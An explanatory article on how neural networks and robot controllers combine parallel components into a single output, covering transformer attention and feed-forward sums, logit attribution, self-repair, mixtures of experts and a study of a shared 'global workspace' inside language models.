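# How AI systems turn parallel computation into one coherent output or plan

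## What runs in parallel in an AI system, and where it becomes one output

An AI system carries out many computations at the same time. Inside a neural network, thousands of small components work in parallel. Some language models write several words at once, some follow several lines of reasoning before they answer, and some companies run several copies of a model on the same task. But the user still gets one answer, and a car can only turn one way at a time. The system therefore has to turn its parallel results into a single output, and how it does this affects both the quality of the output and the ways it can go wrong. Roboticists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they had to steer one vehicle with several independent control programs.

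### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Suppose a user types "The driver swerved to avoid the" and the model has to supply the next word. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each of the six words is one token. The model stores a vector, or row of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and the computation starts from the vectors for these six tokens.

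From then on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

A layer does two things, one after the other. First come the attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions to the current one. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one head adds this to position *i*:

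$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned numbers that determines what the head copies. The weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1, determine how much it copies from each position. The head computes each weight by using a separate learned matrix to measure how well the vectors at the two positions match. At the final "the", one head might copy mostly from "swerved" and another mostly from "driver".

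All the heads in a layer start from the same vectors, and no head receives what the others in its layer are producing. The layer simply adds up their outputs:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(i)$$

It is fair to think of the heads as making independent contributions to a sum. The original description of the transformer instead joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two descriptions are equivalent.

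Next come the feed-forward units, or neurons. Each unit compares the residual stream with a learned pattern, and the strength of the match, $n_u$, scales a fixed vector $w_u$ that belongs to that unit. The layer adds these up as well:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \sum_u n_u w_u$$

A transformer therefore computes in parallel within each of these steps but runs the steps one after another. Gaperon performs 64 such additions in sequence, two per layer. A head in layer 20 can use what a unit in layer 5 wrote, but the unit in layer 5 can't use anything from layer 20 in the same run.

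After the last layer, only the vector at the final position matters for the next word. Each position can read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones, so the final position is the only one with access to the whole input. The model multiplies this vector by another learned matrix and obtains one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

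$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

If a vocabulary has just three tokens, "tree", "dog" and "idea", with logits 3, 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, a component that raises the logit of "tree" also lowers the probability of "dog", even if it leaves the logit of "dog" unchanged.

This completes one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the layers. There is still no word at the end of it, only a distribution over words. The word comes from sampling, in which the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities. In about seven runs out of ten it would draw "tree". It then appends the token to the text, and the model reads its own output as part of the input to the next pass. Repeating this builds up the probability of a whole text as a product:

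$$P(\text{text})=P(t_1)\times P(t_2\mid t_1)\times P(t_3\mid t_1,t_2)\times\cdots$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. If the software draws "dog" when "tree" was more likely, every later word has to make sense after "dog", and the text contains no record that "tree" was more likely. Later words agree with earlier ones largely because sampling gives the model a single sequence to continue.

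### Four scales

The forward pass is the smallest scale at which AI systems work in parallel. In each pass, the model combines the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward units into one set of probabilities for the next token.

Some models produce several tokens in the same pass, choosing each one before the others are fixed, but the tokens still have to form one stretch of text. The same problem arises with robot movements. The slides for Stanford's course *Imitation Learning* (2026) describe a common alternative to having a robot make a new decision 50 times a second. The network predicts a chunk of upcoming actions at once, and the robot carries them out before the next decision.

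On a larger scale, a model can run several lines of reasoning in parallel from the same question. Each line has its own tokens and may reach a different conclusion, so the system must produce one answer from them.

The largest scale involves agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. If five agents each write part of a program, the parts have to combine into one program that runs, but agents sometimes duplicate or undo one another's work.

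The parts of an AI system generally share less as the scale grows. Training adjusts all the heads and units of a network together to produce the same output, and they communicate through vectors with thousands of dimensions. Two agents mostly exchange text and files, and often nobody has trained them as a team. What makes a single network coherent may therefore not work for a group of agents.

### Two good plans with a bad average

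Averaging, the obvious way to get one result from many, can combine good options into a bad one. *Imitation Learning* (2023), a set of course notes, gives the example of a car with a tree in front of it. The car can pass on the left or the right, but the average of the two takes it straight into the tree.

A network can learn this mistake from perfectly good drivers. In behavioural cloning, engineers train a network to copy the recorded actions of experts, often by making the squared difference between its action and theirs as small as possible. Write −1 for a swerve to the left, +1 for a swerve to the right and 0 for straight on, and suppose that half the drivers went each way. If the network outputs the action *a*, its expected error is

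$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2=a^2+1$$

The error is smallest at *a* = 0, which means driving into the tree. It is 1 there and 2 for either swerve, so the crash has half the error of anything the experts did. A bigger network with more data would only learn the same average more exactly.

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, stated the general principle that minimising squared error yields the average of the correct values, which need not itself be correct. His remedy was a network that outputs a probability distribution, which can have several separate peaks. One of his test problems was a robot arm, which can often reach the same point with quite different joint angles. Averaging those angles can produce a posture that does not reach the point, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*.

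The failure also occurs on physical robots. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle. The researchers collected 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. Standard behavioural cloning pushed the block forward, towards the obstacle. The researchers' own controller, which moves towards whichever states it estimates to be closest to the goal, went to one side and got the block around the obstacle.

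How often this matters in practice is less clear. Stanford's lecturers tell their students that it happens all the time, especially when several people have collected the data. But Datres and colleagues found few such forks in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where simple regression, which outputs one value per situation, remained competitive. A driving test in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) had mixed results. On three stretches of road with side roads, a regression model swerved towards the side road 89% of the time, more than the models that could represent several options. But the other models did not need fewer interventions from the safety driver overall, probably because so little of the route offered a real choice. Most likely, averaging does little harm until the options split, but can then do a great deal of harm.

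### Adding, selecting, ordering and sharing

A transformer constantly adds things up, but it avoids the problem that makes the car hit the tree, where steering left and steering right cancel out, for two reasons. First, steering has only one dimension, while a residual stream has thousands, so two heads can write into separate parts of the space and both contributions survive the addition. Second, the model's final sum consists of scores for candidate words. The model adds up the support for "left" and the support for "right" separately, so it never has to produce a word halfway between them.

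The system then selects a winner, either by taking the highest score or by drawing at random. An example from robotics shows why it helps to add scores before selecting. *Command and Behavior Fusion*, a set of lecture slides by Kaminka, describes a robot with two control programs. The obstacle-avoidance program allows headings from 20 to 160 degrees, with 90 preferred, and the goal-seeking program allows headings from −30 to 30 degrees, with 0 preferred. If the robot follows either program's preference, it takes a heading that the other program doesn't allow. Averaging the two preferred headings gives 45 degrees, which is still outside the goal-seeking program's range, even though both programs allow any heading from 20 to 30 degrees.

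The robot can find this overlap if each program scores every heading instead of proposing only the best one. In Kaminka's numbers for a similar case, a heading of 30 degrees receives 30 points for avoiding obstacles and 10 for approaching the goal, for a total of 40. A heading of 160 degrees receives 60 points for avoidance but loses 30 for the goal, so it comes second. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes a navigation system for mobile robots that uses this kind of voting and so does not need to average commands. Kaminka cautions that a compromise can also be inadequate for every program, and that the robot sometimes has to choose between them.

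Putting steps in order deals with choices that depend on one another. *Lecture 3*, a student's course notes, gives the example of a highway where fast traffic keeps to the right-hand lane and slow traffic to the left-hand one. Driving fast on the right is fine, and so is driving slowly on the left. Suppose each is equally common in the data, and a network picks speed and lane independently. Both picks will look reasonable, and half the time the car will be in the wrong lane for its speed. The cure is to pick the speed first and then the lane, given the speed:

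$$P(\text{speed},\text{lane})=P(\text{speed})\,P(\text{lane}\mid\text{speed})$$

A language model follows the same rule when it writes one token after another. This takes more time, because each choice can be made only after the one before it.

Components can also share information through a common store. If one component of the car's software records "passing on the left" where all the others can read it, steering, braking and indicators can act on it at the same time. The residual stream is such a store. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. They expect it to be crowded, because a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. Some heads and neurons seem to clear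 out what earlier layers wrote. Limited capacity is essential to a workspace, a common store that can hold only some of the system's information at any time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that something like a workspace has emerged inside language models. A common store does not settle disagreements, so if one component writes "left" and another writes "right", the system still has to select one.

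Most systems combine several of these methods. In an ordinary language model, attention heads and neurons add their outputs to a common store, sampling selects a token, and the model feeds that token back in as input, so it produces tokens in order.

### Three senses of coherence

Coherence broadly means that the parts of an output or a course of action fit a single answer, plan or goal. Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

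In one sense, an output is coherent if its parts fit together. A plan that puts a car in the fast lane at low speed is incoherent in this sense, and so is an essay whose conclusion contradicts its second paragraph.

Successive actions also need to serve one plan. A car heading for a tree might choose sensibly between left and right at every moment and still hit it, if it chooses left now and right a fifth of a second later. This is a practical risk with diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into an action, because different starting numbers can lead to different sides of the tree. In *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a basic policy of this type kept left and right as separate options, but it could be inconsistent in complex city driving without a set route. Predicting actions in chunks helps because the car keeps to its choice at least until the chunk ends.

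The last is stability, meaning that a system behaves the same way across repeated runs and over long periods. Sampling reduces stability by design. With the probabilities from the earlier example, two runs of the same model on the same text would draw the same next token only about 57% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. It's fine for a car to pass the tree on the left one day and on the right the next, but a patient who asks the same question about a dose on both days should get the same answer.

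## How a model's components add up to one next word

Since attention heads and feed-forward units all add to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of their contributions and the last token's starting vector. In the matrix that turns this vector into logits, each token of the vocabulary has its own row of numbers. Multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so the logit of token *k* splits into one term per component:

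$$z_k = x\cdot r_k=\sum_j c_j\cdot r_k$$

Here $x$ is the final vector, $c_j$ is what component *j* added to it, and $r_k$ is the row for token *k*. If a head's vector points in roughly the same direction as the row for "tree", the head raises the logit of "tree", and if it points the opposite way, the head lowers it. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also splits each head's term by the prompt words the head copied from.

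The equation leaves out one step. Just before the last multiplication, the model normalises the vector, which means dividing it by a measure of its own size. That size depends on all the components together, so no component has a contribution entirely its own. The usual way round this is to compute the divisor once, during a normal run, and hold it fixed:

$$\text{contribution of } j \text{ to } k=\frac{c_j\cdot r_k}{\text{size}(x)}$$

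The terms then add up to the logit again, but a component's term no longer predicts exactly how the logit changes if that component's output is removed. If removing it shrinks the vector by a tenth, the model divides by a smaller number, and the other components' contributions grow by about 11%. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the fixed-divisor estimate. The average gap was 49% of the average true effect. They then retrained a copy with constants in place of the divisors. The copy predicted text almost as well as the original, and the error fell to zero.

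### Why one component can veto a word

The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit. Since $e^{a+b}=e^a e^b$, adding contributions to a logit multiplies their effects on the probability:

$$p_k\propto\prod_j e^{c_{jk}}$$

where $c_{jk}$ is the contribution of component *j* to token *k*. A contribution of +1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, and a contribution of −5 divides them by about 148. One strongly negative component can therefore veto a token that the others support.

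Adding logits lets one component nearly rule out a word that another favors, which averaging probabilities doesn't allow. Suppose there are only two candidate words, and one component on its own would give the first word 88% while another would give it 0.25%. These correspond to logit leads of +2 and −6 over the second word. Adding them gives −4, or a probability of 1.8%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 44%, because in an average of two, one component can at most halve the probability the other gives.

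The next example, with invented numbers, has a model completing "iPhone was developed by" after reading a false statement that Google developed it.

| Component | "Apple" | "Google" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that recall the fact | +3.0 | 0 |
| Heads that copy from the prompt | 0 | +4.0 |
| Suppressing head | 0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Between these two words, "Apple" gets about 62%. Without the suppressing head, "Google" would win with 73%, so the head makes "Apple" the answer without adding anything to its logit. The effect of the head's −1.5 on the probabilities depends on the rest of the sum. If the copying heads had added 9.0, the same suppression would have lowered "Google" only from 99.8% to 98.9%. For this reason, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out, contributions to a logit can't be read as contributions to a probability.

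*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how models respond to an instruction not to use a particular word. The feed-forward layers raised the forbidden word's logit at every late layer, whether or not the model then produced it. Attention lowered the logit in the last layers, but not always by enough to keep the model from producing the word.

Most negative contributions to a token's logit are not specific to that token. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that thousands of components lowered the logit of any given token in every context, and that a token that had narrowly lost was pushed down about as much as one picked at random from the vocabulary. A component that lowers every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so a negative contribution is informative only when compared with the same component's contribution to a competing token.

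### Facts against false statements

The iPhone example comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced that phrase for cases where two processes inside a model support different answers. The prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact leads to "Apple", and copying from the prompt leads to "Google". The researchers ran 10,000 such prompts through GPT-2 small and repeated the work on Pythia 6.9B, which is roughly 60 times larger.

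GPT-2 ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of cases. To find out why, the researchers computed how much more each component added to the logit of "Google" than to the logit of "Apple". The first five layers made almost no difference. In later layers, the attention heads contributed more than the feed-forward units, and a few heads accounted for most of their effect. For example, two of the twelve heads in layer 9 made up 65% of that layer's contribution to the false word.

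Two heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, supplied about 70% of all the opposition to the false word. They mainly read from the position of "Google" in the first sentence and lowered that word's logit, rather than looking up the fact or specifically promoting "Apple". Disabling both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%.

The researchers also strengthened the two heads by making the weight each gives to the position of "Google" five times larger. Changing these two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, changing three weights raised the share from 30% to 50%.

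In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and found a flaw in the data. The prompts should have included only facts that the model gets right without the false statement, but GPT-2 ranked the true word first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 facts. The main findings held on a corrected set for both GPT-2 and Pythia.

These results carried over less well to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. The two words still competed, but only one head stood out as a strong copier, and support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off the copier, or boosting the two heads that most supported the true word, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

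Changing the prompt's second sentence to a question ("What company developed iPhone?") also raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 50%, without any change to its heads. Boosting the two heads as well left only 175 false answers out of 4,329, but more than 1,300 answers were then neither the true answer nor the false one, as one would expect if the heads make one word less likely without making the other more likely. Results also varied by subject. Over half the original prompts were about cars or computers, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Boosting the heads gave true answers a majority in only three subject categories. The competition seems to be general, but the small set of heads that determines the outcome depends on the model and the kind of sentence.

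### Relevant and irrelevant context

Even irrelevant text can change a model's answer. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed 38% of Llama 3 8B's answers by putting an unrelated sentence before the query. The model completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but switched to "Japanese" when "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" came first. Accuracy fell only from 47% to 43%, partly because many of the answers had already been wrong.

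To trace the two answers, the researchers added noise to the words of the context or the query, then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time and measured how far each answer recovered. They found one pathway carrying information from the query and another from the context. Both were active whichever answer won. When the context's answer won, the context pathway had a peak effect of 2.28 on the difference in log-probability between the answers, compared with 1.10 for the query pathway. When the query's answer won, the figures were closer, at 1.25 and 1.37.

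They then blocked the flow from the context to the final position in layers 17 and 24, which flipped 465 of 1,000 answers from the context's candidate to the query's. Blocking the query's flow when its candidate had been winning flipped 225 of 1,000 the other way. Blocking two random layers had a much weaker effect on the probabilities, so the location matters, but more than half the answers stayed the same under either intervention. A larger model did not solve the problem, since the context supplied the top answer in roughly a quarter of cases in both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 70-billion-parameter one.

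### Where logit attribution goes wrong

Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama spreads the work over more heads or whether their method missed the important ones. They had reason for doubt because the last layer supplied about half of the final logits of both words, and they could not explain why.

Direct logit attribution counts only a component's direct contribution to the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes how this can mislead, especially for early attention heads. A later head may amplify or cancel what an early head wrote. An early head may also fetch information that doesn't favor any particular word until a feed-forward layer converts it, in which case the head scores zero even though the answer depends on it.

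*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) compares the contributions attributed to a model's parts with their actual contributions. In models whose outputs were linear in their parts, the two agreed to numerical precision. With a feed-forward network added, the median attributed contribution was off by 43–48%. The ranking of the parts was more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.8, so attribution may still be a reasonable way to find a model's important parts even where the numbers are wrong.

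A small total can also hide larger contributions that cancel out. In one example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the final layer added 0.7 logits to the margin between candidate words. Within that layer, features related to checking and verification added 3.5, but other features cancelled most of it. Some methods that trace credit back from a single logit also entirely miss heads that have a suppressing effect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports this weakness in its own technique.

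### Self-repair

The obvious check is to remove a component and see what changes, a procedure known as ablation. But the drop in the answer's logit is often smaller than the component's contribution, because later components make up part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by the shortfall, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) does:

$$\Delta\text{logit}\approx-\text{direct effect}+\text{self-repair}$$

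In the iPhone example, the copying heads add 4.0 to the logit of "Google", which totals 2.5. Removing them should lower it to −1.5. But suppose the suppressing head acts only on a word the model is already about to predict, as one well-studied head in GPT-2 small does. Without the copying heads, it has nothing to suppress, so the logit falls to 0. That is a drop of 2.5 instead of 4.0, which makes self-repair 1.5. All of this self-repair comes from the lost suppression, not from a backup component becoming active.

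Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair works like this. Earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to act as backups, and the most systematic study had concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons by degrees, from normal ($\lambda=1$) through absent ($\lambda=0$) to fully reversed ($\lambda=-1$), and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

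$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 later components, 68 changed steadily with the signal, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. For 52 of these components, the slope $\gamma$ was negative. They worked against the main neurons even in the intact model, and ablation removed that opposition. The researchers had picked the components because their weights favoured or disfavoured words related to truth, and they tested only one task with a one-word answer, so it is too early to say how much of self-repair works this way.

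*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) supports part of the argument. As researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M, suppression from other heads fell almost to zero. Backup heads also increased their contribution, but not when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups, so at least some of the backup response must travel through other components. Because other heads can compensate in both ways, a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that the removed component was unimportant.

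### Several circuits for one task

Different sets of numbers can have the same sum, and a model may similarly have more than one way to reach an answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a version of this for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. If two sets of connections overlap little but contribute nearly the same total to the output, either set alone can preserve the model's accuracy. The proof treats the model as approximately linear and does not establish how often such pairs occur.

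Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for separate mechanisms within the same task in three models. They wrote several variants of four simple tasks, such as sentences with two people or three. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested whether it also worked on another variant of the same task. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box. A circuit found with questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the full model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The one-way cases are ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are therefore the clearest evidence for separate mechanisms.

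The opposite mistake, treating two mechanisms as one, is also easy to make. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions, the standard method merged the two tasks' mechanisms into a single circuit that reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes. The circuits found on each task separately were nearly useless on the other task, and 98% of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of those circuits.

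Whether two circuits count as different also depends on the size of the components being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. In Google's Gemma-2 models, the circuits identified with one common method shared most of their heads and layers between any two tasks. Their overlap in single neurons was at most 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, except between two closely related sets of exam questions. Different computations can apparently use the same layers but largely different neurons.

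### Mixtures of experts

In the models described so far, every component runs on every token, however little it contributes. Many of today's largest models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has several feed-forward networks, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small learned component called a router decides which ones. The layer's output is

$$y=\sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

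where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i* and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. In a common design, the router scores all the experts, keeps the highest few and applies softmax to their scores. If it keeps two out of eight, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The other six have a weight of zero and don't run, which saves most of the computation.

This is a weighted average, but it rarely has the problem of the car and the tree, because training adjusts the experts and the router together, so each expert learns to produce output that is useful when combined with the others' output. However, the choice of experts can change abruptly. If the second and third experts have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other and noticeably change the output.

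Logit attribution works here as before, with each expert's term multiplied by its weight. Ablation needs more care, because if a researcher excludes an expert from the router's choice, the next-best expert replaces it and the weights adjust, so the layer compensates by design. The weights also usually reflect developers' efforts to balance tokens across experts, not only which expert suits the token best. Without such efforts, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get more training and receive even more tokens, so developers usually add a penalty or a correction to the scores to spread tokens more evenly.

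## The concepts inside a language model that many of its circuits share

A model can choose between "Apple" and "Google" by adding up contributions, but many answers depend on an intermediate result that several components need. If a question is about France, the circuits that recall capitals, languages and currencies all need the country as an input, which is easiest if "France" is represented in the same way for all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) presents evidence that Claude models have developed such a shared representation without anyone designing it.

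The researchers took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work fast, in parallel and largely in isolation. A small part of their information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors for any of them to use. The workspace has little room, so pieces of information compete to enter it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe the neuronal version of the theory, which they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, information enters the workspace abruptly. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either spreads widely and sustains itself, which they call ignition, or dies away. The theory is meant to explain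 which information people are conscious of, but its claims about sharing, capacity and competition can apply to any system with parallel parts.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

Direct logit attribution ignores what later layers do with a component's output. The Jacobian lens estimates the effect of those layers.

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\Delta h$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position *t*. The remaining layers pass the change on, and the final vector shifts at that position and at later positions that read from it. For a small change, the shift at position $t'$ is approximately

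$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'}\approx\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\Delta h_{\ell,t}$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the earlier vector on each number in the later one.

These effects depend on the prompt. If the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" in the middle of the model makes the answer "8" more likely. In most other texts, it would mainly make the model more likely to say "spider", now or some words later. To isolate this general tendency, the researchers average the Jacobian over a thousand passages of text, over every position in them and over all the positions that follow:

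$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one matrix per layer. To read a vector from that layer, they multiply it by this matrix and then treat the product as if it were the model's final vector:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row $r_k$ for each token, and "norm" is the usual normalisation. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to say at some point. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the logit lens gives mostly noise in earlier layers where the Jacobian lens still shows recognisable concepts.

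Multiplying a token's row by the averaged matrix gives a direction for that token in each layer, $v_k=r_kJ_\ell$, which the researchers call its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of all vectors that are sums of a few J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients:

$$\sum_{k\in S}c_kv_k,\qquad c_k\ge 0,\quad |S|\le 25$$

The sum must be limited to a few terms because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so an unrestricted sum could reproduce any vector. The researchers usually allow at most 25 terms, roughly the number of J-lens vectors they found active at once. They can then split any residual-stream vector into the closest such sum, called its J-space component, and a remainder.

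### Swapping one concept for another

The words in a readout might only reflect work that the model does elsewhere. The researchers therefore edited the J-space and checked whether the answer changed. They measured how much of each of two J-lens vectors the residual stream contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. With the two vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the amounts are $c=V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the edited vector is

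$$h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If "spider" had an amount of 5 and "ant" an amount of 0.5, "ant" would have 5 after the swap and "spider" 0.5.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers used the lens to find it in the middle layers. When they replaced it there with "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, which require the model to infer an unstated fact before it can answer. They picked each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

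Swaps of an intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier than direct swaps of the answer, such as "8", by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model reasons from the intermediate concept. If swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" worked only because that vector already contained some of the answer, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

Other representations of "spider" might work just as well as the J-lens vector. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The J-space component made up only about 10–15% of the variance of these representations. Yet across 90 prompts, swapping this component alone changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When the researchers swapped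 the remainder but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the answer changed only 6% of the time. The remainder therefore seems to affect the answer mostly through the J-space.

The results were similar when the model only had to name something. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, and it said "Rugby" instead of "Soccer" after the researchers swapped the two concepts. The researchers also split averaged representations of such concepts into a J-space component and a remainder, then swapped each part at equal strength. Swapping the J-space component put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swaps can also work on words the model has planned but not yet written, such as a rhyme at the end of a line.

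### One vector with many readers

In a workspace, many different operations should be able to use the same entry. The researchers wrote prompts that asked for different facts about France and made the same edit inside the model each time, replacing "France" with "China". The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

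The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps per question. The new answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked but none of the 48 number swaps did. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The test therefore gives strong evidence of a shared representation for countries but much weaker evidence for concepts in general.

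The model's weights provide separate evidence of broadcasting. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer responds up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, but it responds no more strongly to the directions in which individual neurons write than to random ones. Attention heads carry the contents of the J-space to later positions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

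The loss was much larger when the model had to report on its own internal state. The researchers added a word's J-lens vector while the model was reading the user's message, then asked which injected thought it detected. With the broadcasting heads switched off, the model named the word in 9% of trials, down from 54%.

### What the model does without the J-space

Some processing does not depend on the shared representation. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with one of four tasks, then swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" while it read the question. When asked to name the language, the model said "French". When it had to use the language to answer a question, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed a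 French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

The pattern held across a small sample of eight passages, and the answers to the first two kinds of question changed on nearly every trial. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, so finding a word in the J-space does not prove that the model needs it for the task.

Sometimes information enters the J-space only when the task requires it. A model that continues text with fixed line lengths must track how many characters are in each line, but the lens showed no such number as it did so. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The swap did not affect where the model broke lines when continuing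 the text.

To test which other tasks depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of middle layers. They kept the vectors for words already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so as to disrupt its reasoning without stopping it from saying its answer. Even when they used the widest range of layers, the model's scores on some tasks barely changed, while its scores on others fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

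| Almost unaffected | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-hop questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering open trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

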